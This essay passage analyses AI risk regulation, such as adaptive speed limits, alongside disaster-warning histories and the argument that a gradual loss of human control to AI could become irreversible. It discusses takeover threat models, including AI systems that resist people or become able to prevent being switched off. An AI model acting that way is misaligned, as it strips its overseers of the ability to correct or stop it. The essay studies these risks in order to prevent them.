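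*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, from Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's article, concludes that the point of a pause is to learn about the harms while it lasts. If nobody can learn during a pause, only someone who is already very worried has a reason to want one.

Laboratory tests can reveal some harms before deployment, such as arithmetic mistakes in a drug-dosing program. Gans thinks testing works less well when the harm depends on how people react, as with a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short trial but changes behaviour once millions use it. Gradual disempowerment would be this kind of harm, since it comes from many firms, governments and citizens adjusting to one another. People may be able to learn about it only by deploying AI widely, and by then withdrawing it may be difficult.

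Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which the regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a restricted setting, then uses the test results to choose between public release and withdrawal. They prefer this to a tax on harmful algorithms because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's expectations. A restricted trial lets the regulator stop while little would be lost by stopping, but it too can miss harms that appear only at full scale.

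Both Gans's model and that of Acemoglu and Lensman also count the absence of visible harm as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a harm would have been to appear by then. Suppose the chance that a technology is harmful is 20%. If a harmful technology would cause visible harm within ten years nine times out of ten, ten years without any reduce that chance to about 2%. If it would do so only one time in ten, the same ten years reduce it to about 18%. A regulator who used the first figure for a harm of the second kind would speed up adoption on almost no evidence. This is a particular danger with latent harms such as those of asbestos, where long periods without visible disease reassured people despite being weak evidence of safety.

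### A speed limit for technology

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. In their model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, for example by training larger models or deploying them more widely. The firm and the regulator learn from each increase in scale, and also from time spent at a given scale. Scaling up risks committing everyone to a dangerous technology, because the scale can never go down, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

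The firm may know more about the technology than the regulator does, and it is more willing to gamble than society is because it captures a disproportionate share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm has learned or how willing it is to gamble, so it looks for a robust policy, one whose worst possible result is as good as it can be.

That policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it had direct control and used only public information, and makes that the maximum. The firm can choose any scale up to that cap. The cap is adaptive because it depends on what the public has learned so far. For example, a city could allow a company up to 100 delivery robots this year and base next year's maximum on the accident record.

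The proof compares the outcome with direct control by the regulator. If the firm scales up to the cap, the outcome is what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stays below the cap, it must have a reason, such as private evidence that the robots' brakes fail in frost. Since the firm gains at least as much as society from success and suffers no more from failure, any reason for the firm to hold back is at least as good a reason for society to want it to. So the regulator never does worse than it would by controlling the technology itself. It can't guarantee anything better, because the firm may have no private information.

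Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust policy that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has reason to replace it midway. Adding fees to the cap to influence how the firm behaves below it can give the same guarantee at the start. But the regulator could later do better by changing the fees, and a firm that foresaw this might adjust its behaviour to take advantage.

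The model can also allow for repairs made during the wait. If safety research or new laws may turn a dangerous technology into a safe one, waiting brings protection as well as knowledge, and a suitably adjusted speed limit is still the best robust policy. The two-period example leaves out this second use of warning time, which depends on someone doing the research or passing the laws.

All of this depends on a regulator that can enforce the cap. The model has only one firm, which never exceeds the cap because the penalty is infinite. Real regulators would have to deal with rivals in other countries and measure the scale of a technology, which is easier for delivery robots than for AI's influence over hiring or public opinion. If a firm can exceed the cap unnoticed, the guarantee fails, because the proof relies on the scale never rising above what the regulator would have chosen. Koh and Sanguanmoo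 leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

They also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. This is a fair use of their model for harms that appear quickly, but it is weaker for a slow loss of influence, which could be under way for three years without producing much evidence.

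A speed limit controls how fast people adopt a technology, but a technology that spreads slowly can still fail overnight. Slower adoption lets people learn more before each further commitment, which helps against both abrupt and gradual harms if someone uses that knowledge to tighten the limit.

### An abrupt and a gradual case in numbers

We can use the formula for expected harm, p × L × (1 − q), to compare an abrupt and a gradual loss of control to AI. The numbers below are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. They illustrate how misjudging the chance of correction can reverse which of the two ranks as worse.

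Suppose an abrupt takeover has a 5% probability of starting. People would have days to respond to a system that resists them, so the chance of correction is also 5%. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.95 × L, or 0.0475 L.

Suppose the gradual case has a 10% probability, because it needs no rebellion and could follow from ordinary commercial decisions. People have a 90% chance of noticing it in time. If they notice, there is a 30% chance that those with the power to act agree in time on what to do, and if they agree, a 40% chance that the action works. The chance of correction is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 10.8%. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.892 × L, or about 0.089 L, nearly twice that of the abrupt case.

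Suppose an analyst thinks people have a 90% chance of seeing a slow process coming, and treats this as the chance of correcting it. The expected harm of the gradual case then appears to be 0.1 × 0.1 × L, or 0.01 L. The analyst concludes that the abrupt takeover is almost five times as bad, when on these numbers it is only about half as bad.

The same mistake would lead the analyst to spend money on noticing rather than on agreement. Raising the chance of noticing from 90% to 100% would reduce the expected harm of the gradual case by 0.0012 L. Raising the chance of agreement from 30% to 60% would reduce it by 0.0108 L, nine times as much.

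Changing some of the inputs could easily reverse the ranking. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the two cases to be equally bad.

| Input | Value used | Value at which the cases are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the gradual case | 10% | 5.3% |
| Probability of the abrupt case | 5% | 9.4% |
| Chance of correcting the gradual case | 10.8% | 52.5% |
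| Size of the gradual loss, relative to the abrupt one | 1 | 0.53 |

Because correction is so unlikely in either case, which one is worse depends mostly on which is more likely. If both had a 5% probability, the gradual case would be slightly less bad, with an expected loss of 0.0446 L against 0.0475 L for the abrupt one. Someone who thinks an abrupt takeover is at least as likely as a gradual loss of control should therefore fear it more, even if they accept everything above about the difficulty of correction.

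Improving a single step of correction would not reverse the ranking. Even if people were certain to agree on action, the chance of correcting the gradual case would rise only to 36%, and its expected harm would still be 0.064 L. The two cases would have equal expected harm if the chances of agreement and of effective action both rose to a little over 76%. So on these numbers, the objection that people would notice a slow decline, organise and push back could succeed, but only with evidence that pushing back usually works. Disaster records include many slow harms that people saw coming, so they offer some evidence on how often it does.

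The relative size of the losses depends partly on values. In the gradual story people keep some influence for forty years, and an analyst who discounts future losses will count the later loss as smaller. If the entire gradual loss came forty years after the abrupt one, a discount rate of about 1.6% a year would make the two cases equal. But an analyst who weights every year of a thousand-year future equally would treat those forty years as only 4% of the loss and still rank the gradual case as worse.

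## Disaster records: whether a slow onset leads to correction

With the invented numbers above, a gradual loss of control caused more expected harm than an abrupt one unless people had a slightly better than even chance of correcting it. Nobody can measure that chance for AI, but disaster records show how people have dealt with other slow harms they saw coming. They also cover fast harms such as cyclones and tsunamis, where a few hours' warning can save most of the people in danger.

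The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 230,000 people. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India, and seismologists detected the earthquake within minutes, but the region had no system for warning people on the beaches. Governments then built one, and during the Indian Ocean earthquakes of 2012 it alerted communities on the Andaman and Nicobar Islands within eight minutes. Tsunamis travel as fast as they did in 2004, but people can now use the time before the waves arrive.

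### Countries with better warning systems

Disaster mortality is nearly six times as high in countries with limited early-warning systems as in countries with more comprehensive ones, according to *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025), an announcement by the WMO, the UN's weather agency. A comprehensive system covers knowledge of the risks, forecasting, delivery of warnings, and plans for acting on them.

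The figure simply compares two groups of countries. WMO and UNDRR (2024), which reported the same ratio a year earlier, put countries with "substantial" to "comprehensive" coverage in one group and the rest in the other. Governments report on their own systems. The ratio does not show how many lives a country would save by improving its warnings, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

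Rich countries can afford both weather radar and sturdy houses. *Early warnings coverage determinants reception and benefits*, a World Bank paper based on an international survey, finds that GDP helps explain how many people a country's warnings reach. UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) notes that warning systems are also more complete where national disaster strategies are more advanced. Cevik and Jalles (2023) studied 135 countries from 1980 to 2020 and found that corruption raises the death toll from natural disasters, even after controlling for economic, demographic, healthcare and institutional differences. If corrupt governments also run poor warning systems, the sixfold gap includes deaths that better warnings would not prevent.

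The World Bank paper also compares households in disaster-hit areas, and finds significantly lower casualty rates among those that received a warning. But a household's chance of being warned depends on its social position, location and access to digital devices, all of which could affect its chance of escaping harm even without a warning.

Following one country over time avoids comparing rich places with poor ones. In Bangladesh, a cyclone in 1970 killed an estimated 300,000 people and another in 1991 killed about 139,000, according to *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*. *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh* gives death tolls of 3,500 for Cyclone Sidr in 2007 and about 20 for Cyclone Amphan in 2020.

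Warnings alone do not explain the decline, and how much they contributed is unknown. The government and the Bangladesh Red Crescent founded a programme to spread cyclone warnings in 1972, 19 years before the 1991 storm, which was also stronger than the one in 1970. *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, credits accountable institutions that invested in warnings, local preparation and fair relief, and reports that millions of people evacuated before Cyclone Amphan. Floods and storms have become less deadly across Asia since the late 1980s, and the University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths* attributes this to a combination of development, better infrastructure and early warning.

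### How many minutes help in a tornado

American forecasters record the lead time for each tornado, which is how many minutes beforehand they issued a warning. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed more than 18,000 tornadoes from 1986 to 2002 in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008). Warnings reduced injuries by over 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but with longer lead times, more people died than with no warning.

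The second half of that result depends on five tornadoes. In Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons explains that the largest tornadoes stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect, so they almost always come with long lead times. An extra hour makes little difference to someone in an ordinary house hit directly by a tornado of the highest category. Some people may also use the time badly. Of 23 people who had recently died in tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri, eight were in cars, which are much more dangerous than houses, though Simmons did not know whether they were trying to outrun the storm.

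Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain, in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, examined 22,587 tornadoes from October 2007 to December 2023. Forecasters issued warnings for 12,889 of them. Of these, 298 (about 2.3%) killed someone, compared with about 0.8% of the tornadoes without a warning. These rates do not show that warnings increase the danger, because 93% of the deadly tornadoes with a warning were strong, while only about 16% of all tornadoes were. They found no significant link between lead time and the chance of a death, but they did not adjust for strength, which could hide a benefit of longer lead times.

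The international comparison makes warnings look more effective than they are, because rich countries are more likely to buy warning systems. The bias is the opposite for tornadoes, where warnings look harmful because strong tornadoes are more likely to prompt them.

A new network of weather radars provides better evidence, because its installation date had nothing to do with the strength of any particular tornado. After the radars were installed, the proportion of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and expected deaths were 45% lower in a regression by Simmons and Sutter. Other things may have improved in the same years, but this is still the strongest sign here that warnings save lives.

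False alarms reduce the benefit of warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that expected deaths are 12% to 29% higher where the proportion of false alarms is one standard deviation higher. This effect is about as large as that of lead time, so forecasters cannot save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms. After a severe tornado outbreak in 2011, people demanded fewer false alarms, and the proportion of tornadoes that struck without a warning then rose from 34% to 47%. Chatwin and colleagues suggest that forecasters were waiting until they were surer before issuing warnings.

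### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

A drought gives months of notice. The 2011 emergency in the Horn of Africa "was not a sudden-onset crisis", according to ENN, a network that publishes on nutrition in emergencies. Forecasts of trouble began in August 2010, when scientists confirmed a La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern that can bring drought to the region. The forecasts became more urgent in November, and the rains over the following weeks were as poor as predicted.

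FEWS NET, which had American funding, and another organisation under the UN's food agency were monitoring Somalia's food supply. FEWS NET's own account, *When early warning is not enough* (2012), reports that the two warned specifically of famine in March 2011. Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012) counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors between August 2010 and July 2011.

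Donors hardly responded until the UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July 2011. They had given $309 million for Somalia that year by then, and a month later the total was $625 million, so they gave more in one month than in the previous seven. By then it was too late for the cheapest remedies, such as buying herders' animals before they weaken and lose their value, which gives families money for food and for keeping the rest of the herd.

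The famine and food shortages in Somalia killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, half of them under five, according to an estimate in Inter Press Service's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi, 2023) puts the toll at 256,000. Tens of thousands had probably died before famine was declared. The formal definition of famine includes a death rate, so a response that waits for a declaration comes after people have died.

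Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and warning systems to find out why nobody acted sooner. Officials knew they would be blamed if they funded a response to a crisis that never came, while blame for acting late would be shared among many people. In some agencies it was unclear who was supposed to decide. Staff in the affected countries forwarded warnings by email to headquarters, where managers might receive a hundred messages a day. One agency's staff kept quiet because they feared overspending their budget.

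A made-up example shows how these incentives cause delay. Suppose that early aid costs 10 and aid that waits until a famine arrives costs 30, counting only money. Early aid is then worthwhile once the chance of famine exceeds one in three. But if an official receives 10 units of blame for unnecessary aid and 3 for late aid, the official minimizes expected blame by waiting until the chance of famine exceeds 10/13, or about 77%. A more accurate forecast would help only if it raised the estimated chance above that threshold sooner.

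Somalia was also an unusually difficult place to help. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the famine areas and had banned most large aid organisations, and donor governments feared that it would get the aid. Malnutrition was so common that, as one aid worker told Bailey, "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". But responses to the same drought were also late in Kenya and Ethiopia, and donors had ignored forecasts of a food crisis in Niger in 2005. A 1995 study had already documented the pattern in five African countries.

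Later droughts in Somalia went less badly. The UN warned of famine again in February 2017, and another severe drought began a few years later, but neither led to a famine declaration. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* estimates 71,100 excess deaths from January 2022 to June 2024 (95% confidence interval 28,200 to 125,100). This is far below the 2010–2012 toll, even though the population had grown. Earlier aid may be one reason, but the droughts and the estimation methods also differed.

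### Slow poisons and the ozone layer

A famine warning usually concerns the next few months, while a warning about a chemical may concern illness decades away. The European Environment Agency collected histories of such warnings in two reports titled *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013). The table lists four of the hazards they cover. The choice of which action to list for each is partly arbitrary, because governments usually took weaker measures first.

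| Hazard | Early warning | Later action | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspectors report harm from the dust | 1999, Britain bans it | 101 |
| Lead in petrol | 1925, doctors object at an official American conference | 1996, the United States bans it for road vehicles | 71 |
| TBT, a poison in boat paint | 1976, oysters begin failing to breed in Arcachon Bay, France | 1982, France restricts it on small boats | 6 |
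| CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators | 1974, chemists predict damage to the ozone layer | 1987, governments sign the Montreal Protocol | 13 |

Many builders who handled asbestos in the 1950s did not know it was dangerous, although inspectors had reported the danger half a century earlier. Britain introduced rules on asbestos dust in 1931, but they covered only part of the industry. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, still kills more than 2,000 people a year there, and for most of them the ban came too late to prevent the disease.

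Ozone depletion is the best-known slow harm that people have largely corrected. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they then tightened the agreement into a phase-out, which every UN member has joined.

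Some conditions favoured correction. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes. Rich countries expected more skin cancer among their own citizens, and they paid into a fund to help poorer countries switch. Ozone also forms naturally, so the layer can recover once the chlorine from CFCs has gone. A UN assessment in 2022 projected that most of it would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 and the part over Antarctica by about 2066, so even this successful correction would take almost eighty years from the signing of the treaty.

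The sudden discovery of the "ozone hole" had an uncertain influence on the Montreal Protocol, because negotiators signed the treaty before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole. The discovery may still have helped, since a slow change alarms people more when it looks abrupt.

We cannot tell from these histories how often people correct slow harms. The European Environment Agency mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be real, and a harm that somebody prevents early leaves little to write about. The second report did review 88 supposed false alarms, and found only four clear cases in which governments had regulated something harmless. Many of the other cases were still unresolved, so this does not mean that the other 84 warnings were right.

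### What reaches the news

According to Oxfam's *Lessons learned can help prevent future disasters and save lives*, aid to the Horn of Africa increased in July 2011, when malnutrition in parts of the region was far beyond the emergency threshold and the crisis was receiving wide media coverage. The coverage itself may have contributed to the increase. In a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined which ones American television news covered and which ones received American government relief.

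They found that for every person a volcano kills, nearly 40,000 people must die in a food shortage for the two disasters to have the same chance of coverage. The ratio is so large partly because the chance of coverage rises slowly with the number of deaths. If ten times as many deaths add ten percentage points to the chance, a type of disaster whose chance is 46 points lower at the same death toll needs 10^4.6, or about 40,000, times as many deaths to be equally likely to get coverage. The ratio is therefore weaker evidence of how many famines went unreported than it seems.

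Food shortages differ from eruptions in more than speed. They tend to happen in poor countries with few foreign reporters, and there is rarely one dramatic moment to film. The comparison shows that slow disasters get much less attention per death, but not that slowness alone is the reason.

Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether news coverage affects relief by using the timing of unrelated events, since severe disasters attract both coverage and aid. The Olympic Games, for example, take up time on the news but do not make an earthquake any less destructive. Disasters during the Games were less likely to be on the news and less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

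This affects the second step of correction, agreeing to act in time. Donors who have read every bulletin may still wait until voters have seen the crisis on television, and slow crises usually get television coverage late.

### The price of overreacting

Dread can also lead people to act quickly and make things worse. Gigerenzer estimated 1,595 extra road deaths after September 11 by comparing the number of fatal crashes in each of the following 12 months with the average for the same month over the previous five years. Fatal crashes were above average in every month, then returned to normal. Driving also increased over the same period, especially on long-distance highways. His estimate is more than six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

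About 43,000 people died on American roads in 2002, so the estimated increase is less than 4% of a year's deaths. Changes in traffic, weather or the economy could produce a difference of that size. In a 2009 study, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon tried to account for such influences. They estimated 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in total.

Jenny Su and colleagues questioned the explanation in another study from the same year. They found more fatal accidents in the north-east, near the attacks, without a matching increase in driving there, which suggests that stress made people drive worse. In 2012, Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier compared the states and found that road deaths had risen most where driving had risen most, and that distance from New York mattered less than how easy it was to drive. Both explanations could be partly right.

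After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but they did not drive more and road deaths did not rise. A dreaded event causes this kind of secondary harm only if people switch to a more dangerous alternative.

Overreaction also costs money. McNamara and colleagues note that US homeland security spending rose dramatically after 2001, and warn that fear of terrorism can draw money away from needs such as education and healthcare. Some of that spending may have prevented attacks, but this would be hard to see in any record.

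Fear of overreacting also does harm. In Somalia, officials were so anxious to avoid wasting money that they waited for proof. Dread seems to push people to overreact to sudden hazards, while its absence lets them wait too long to respond to slow ones.

### Which step fails

Failure to notice was rarely the problem in these slow harms. The Somali warnings were early and accurate, and Molina and Rowland described the threat to the ozone layer before anyone had seen the damage. But the records include only slow harms that somebody eventually noticed, so they probably make noticing look easier than it is.

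The most common failure was not agreeing to act in time. In 2022, 77% of the countries with early-warning systems reported that they could send out warnings, but only 46% reported having local plans for acting on them. People agreed to act faster on boat paint in France, where oyster farmers were losing their livelihoods, than on asbestos, whose victims fell ill one by one, decades after exposure.

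Once people acted, the results were mixed. Evacuation works well against cyclones, and the phase-out of CFCs is working. Asbestos bans, however, do not help people who have already breathed the fibres. In Somalia, aid agencies saved many lives after July 2011 even with al-Shabaab in control, which suggests that earlier action could have saved more.

Bailey proposes that donors and agencies agree before the next crisis on a plan that starts with cheap steps nobody would regret, and on triggers that release more money as the danger grows. An official who pays out because rainfall has dropped below an agreed level has less to fear if the famine never comes. The triggers depend on a measure that everyone accepts, such as rainfall or child malnutrition. It is harder to name an equivalent for a gradual loss of human influence.

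## The argument that a gradual loss of control to AI would be just as final

The donors who responded late to the famine in Somalia still had their money and their staff when the next drought came. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a gradual loss of human influence to AI would allow no such second attempt, because it would wear away the means of correcting it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they cannot run without people's labour and thought.

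2. AI can increasingly supply that labour and thought, and competition pushes firms and governments to use it.

3. The resulting changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

4. People therefore lose the means of regaining influence along with the influence itself, until the loss is effectively irreversible.

People control these systems explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, by taking part in them. A government that wants to evict a thousand families needs officials to sign the orders and police to carry them out, and some of them may refuse. If software signs the orders and machines carry them out, that check disappears, even though nobody has changed a law or cancelled an election.

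In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If so, people's rights may weaken as people become less useful. But pensioners in rich democracies receive a great deal of public money though few of them work, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour the state does not need. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on the work of younger people. No modern democracy has managed without the labour of most of its adults, so we cannot tell from history which view is right.

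Competition would lead people to give up a position that protects them. A freight company whose managers take two days to approve a contract loses business to a rival whose AI approves it in seconds. Duvenaud thinks this would happen even if everybody had a personal AI that served them perfectly, since managers would still have to keep their companies in business.

The pressures then spread from one institution to another. A parliament that tried to protect jobs by taxing automation would face companies that had grown rich from it, voters who got their news from AI systems, and a treasury that relied on the same companies for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy, the state and public opinion to lose the ability to correct one another as all three change together.

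This explains why influence might decline, but not why the decline would be permanent. A conference version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describes the loss as "effectively irreversible". The word "effectively" allows for some chance of recovery.

### A slow build-up and a fast collapse

Slow damage could also become permanent through what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms leave a society too weak to recover from a shock. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and networks of hijacked household devices attack critical infrastructure.

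Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse, and AI failures spread through hospitals and communications. People who no longer trust any source of information struggle to cooperate on repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The fast final collapse is the part that would provoke dread. But a society with working institutions might have restored the electricity and recovered. The blackout becomes a catastrophe because of the years of damage before it. Anyone who dated the catastrophe from the blackout would miss the period when people could most easily have prevented it.

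Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection could spread a collapse to every country and leave no unharmed neighbour to help. It would not necessarily make recovery impossible, though, and most economies did recover from the pandemic. Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger case for permanence because the process they describe would weaken the ability to recover.

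### When it becomes too late

A slow process can pass its point of no return while people still hold every office and make every formal decision. Kokotajlo gives two examples. In one, many weak, specialised AI systems spread through the economy and improve much faster than safety methods do. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. In the other, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise, and it has made public debate so factional that nobody can get governments to take the danger seriously.

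Gabriel Alfour distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. Humanity passes the hard point when AI systems become able to prevent people from switching them off, even if people agree to try. It passes the soft point when people could still switch the systems off but no longer want to, perhaps because they depend on them for their income, defence or romantic lives.

Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first and would be about as hard to reverse. Attachment to AI systems can make them harder to withdraw (OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying customers after users missed it). But a commenter on Alfour's essay objected that political will comes and goes. A government unwilling to restrict AI this year may be willing after the next election, particularly if AI has caused mass unemployment. Alfour replied that he meant a stage at which interests tied to AI have captured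 so much of society that no independent will remains. This makes his claim more coherent, but it also means that widespread reluctance to restrict AI is not enough to reach the soft point.

Dependence can also bring a soft point close to a hard one. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system run its pharmacy and operating theatres. In the first year, switching it off would cause a difficult week. Fifteen years later, the staff who knew the old procedures have retired one by one, and switching it off would kill patients. Managers who refuse to do so are making a reasonable choice between the bad options that remain.

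A critic of Kokotajlo's essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. The critic gave the example of a one-kilogram ball falling towards a net that can stop it only while its momentum is below some limit. The momentum grows by 9.8 units every second, so a net with a limit of 20 can no longer stop the ball after about two seconds, and a net with a limit of 40 after about four. We cannot know when it becomes too late to stop the ball without knowing the net's limit.

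Kokotajlo answered that he had tied the idea to a "we", the people trying to reduce the risk, and to the influence they have now. That is sensible for planning a career, which was his purpose. But a claim that the loss is final has to cover the strongest intervention anyone could make, because a head of government or a general strike might still be able to change course when a small group of researchers could not.

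People can also move the point of no return. For example, a law requiring hospitals to keep enough trained staff to work without AI would push it later. Anyone who says it is already too late should therefore be able to list the interventions they have ruled out.

### How a slow decline can hide an abrupt loss

The critic also doubted that people lose their influence at any identifiable moment, since they lose a little of it every year. But a gradual loss can still be final. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes processes in which a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it. A criminal gang takes over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, and each success makes the next one easier. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

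They divide the capacity to respond into reasoning, coordination and implementation, which correspond closely to the three steps of correction. Because correction requires all three, a spiral that moderately weakens each step greatly reduces the overall chance of success. If the chance of completing each step falls from 90% to 60%, the chance of correction falls from about 73% to about 22%.

The spiral becomes unstoppable when people's capacity to contain the problem falls below the growing amount they need. This can happen without any visible event, as in this invented example. Suppose people start with 100 units of capacity and lose 1.5 units a year. Containing the problem takes 20 units at first, and that amount grows by 4% a year.

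| Year | Capacity people have | Capacity they need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 85 | 30 |
| 20 | 70 | 44 |
| 27 | 59.5 | 57.7 |
| 28 | 58 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 96 |

Between year 27 and year 28, people lose the power to correct course. They still have 58% of their original capacity, and that capacity fell no more that year than in any other. Someone who took the forty years of decline as the warning time would overestimate it by more than a decade.

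The table also shows why delay is tempting. A full response would take about a third of people's capacity in year 10 and a little under two thirds in year 20. At both dates they can still wait a while longer, but the share required keeps rising. Keeping their capacity at 100 would only postpone the threshold to about year 41, because the requirement keeps growing. To avoid the threshold altogether, they would have to stop that growth or increase their capacity just as fast.

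*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a simulation with a similar result. In Sahoo's account, governments spend their money and expertise on visible crises, and the specialists who could prevent slower harms leave. Human institutions fall below the threshold within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if there are safeguards such as registers for contesting automated decisions. These figures depend on the equations Sahoo chose and are not estimates from data, so the simulation is only an illustration. Its reasoning fits the disaster records, in which slow crises attracted money late.

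Real societies could not draw such a table, because nobody can measure the two columns. *Disempowerment spirals* warns that people usually cannot pinpoint the threshold. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version adds that the only way to find out whether an organisation can still do something is to have it try, and compares this to a bank failure. For months, a bank can be unable to repay its depositors without anyone noticing, until enough of them ask for their money on the same day.

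### Whether the living could recover

Extinction leaves nobody to try again, whereas after a gradual loss of control to AI, billions of people would still be alive, and their descendants might regain some influence a century later. The gradual loss would be as final as extinction only if the chance of such a recovery were negligible.

A small yearly chance of regaining control adds up over time. If the chance stayed at 1% a year, people would have a 63% chance of succeeding within a century and would almost certainly succeed within a thousand years. But if it started at 1% and halved every twenty years, their chance of ever succeeding would be only about 25%. Whether the loss is final therefore depends less on how weak people are at the start than on whether they keep getting weaker.

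Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to think they would. Workers can strike only while somebody needs their work. Revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire or changed sides, and machines might do neither. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution, and compare people in their most extreme scenario to "cattle in an industrial farm". Culture might also change, so that later generations would not miss influence they had never had.

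These are reasons to expect the chance of recovery to shrink, but they don't show that it will reach zero. The institutions that hold power could break down or quarrel, or an AI system could turn out to value human freedom and hand some control back. So, strictly speaking, gradual disempowerment is less final than extinction. If people had a 25% chance of eventually recovering control, the expected harm would be about a quarter lower than that of an equally large permanent loss, not counting the influence they lost in the meantime.

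Both AI scenarios leave everyone alive, so this difference does not distinguish them. How people lost control could still affect their chances of regaining it. A week after an abrupt takeover, millions of people would still know how to run a power grid, a court or a parliament. Forty years into a gradual loss, most people with those skills would have retired or died, and their successors might never have learned them. But a system that seized control would probably guard it, while a society that drifted into dependence might face no active opponent. It is unclear which effect matters more, so there is no good reason to assume that the gradual loss is easier to undo.

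### Would people fight back?

Jedlička thinks people would resist before the process got that far. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. People already resist AI through hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and union contracts that restrict its use in film and television writing. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

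He also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union has long regulated markets and protected workers, and China's Communist Party keeps a strong grip on its economy, so AI may spread at different speeds and take different forms. A country where people kept their influence could show others how to regain theirs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that countries compete just as companies do, and that a country that held back might come to depend on those that did not.

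Jedlička describes a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very advanced AI could cause political upheaval strong enough to redirect or stop its development before the technology arrives. A prediction of disempowerment might then prove false because it frightened people into preventing it. Dread could be useful in this way, because alarm about a slow process could create the agreement that slow processes usually lack.

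Jedlička goes too far in claiming that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh says the zigzag line in her graph of an accumulative catastrophe represents local recoveries, and she asks how to detect the point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. She also describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it, so that resistance speeds up the loss. She and Jedlička therefore disagree partly about what resistance achieves, not only about whether it happens.

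His historical examples do not settle that. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. British workers later improved their position through unions and the vote, and the unions' power depended on employers needing workers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI would take away this source of power.

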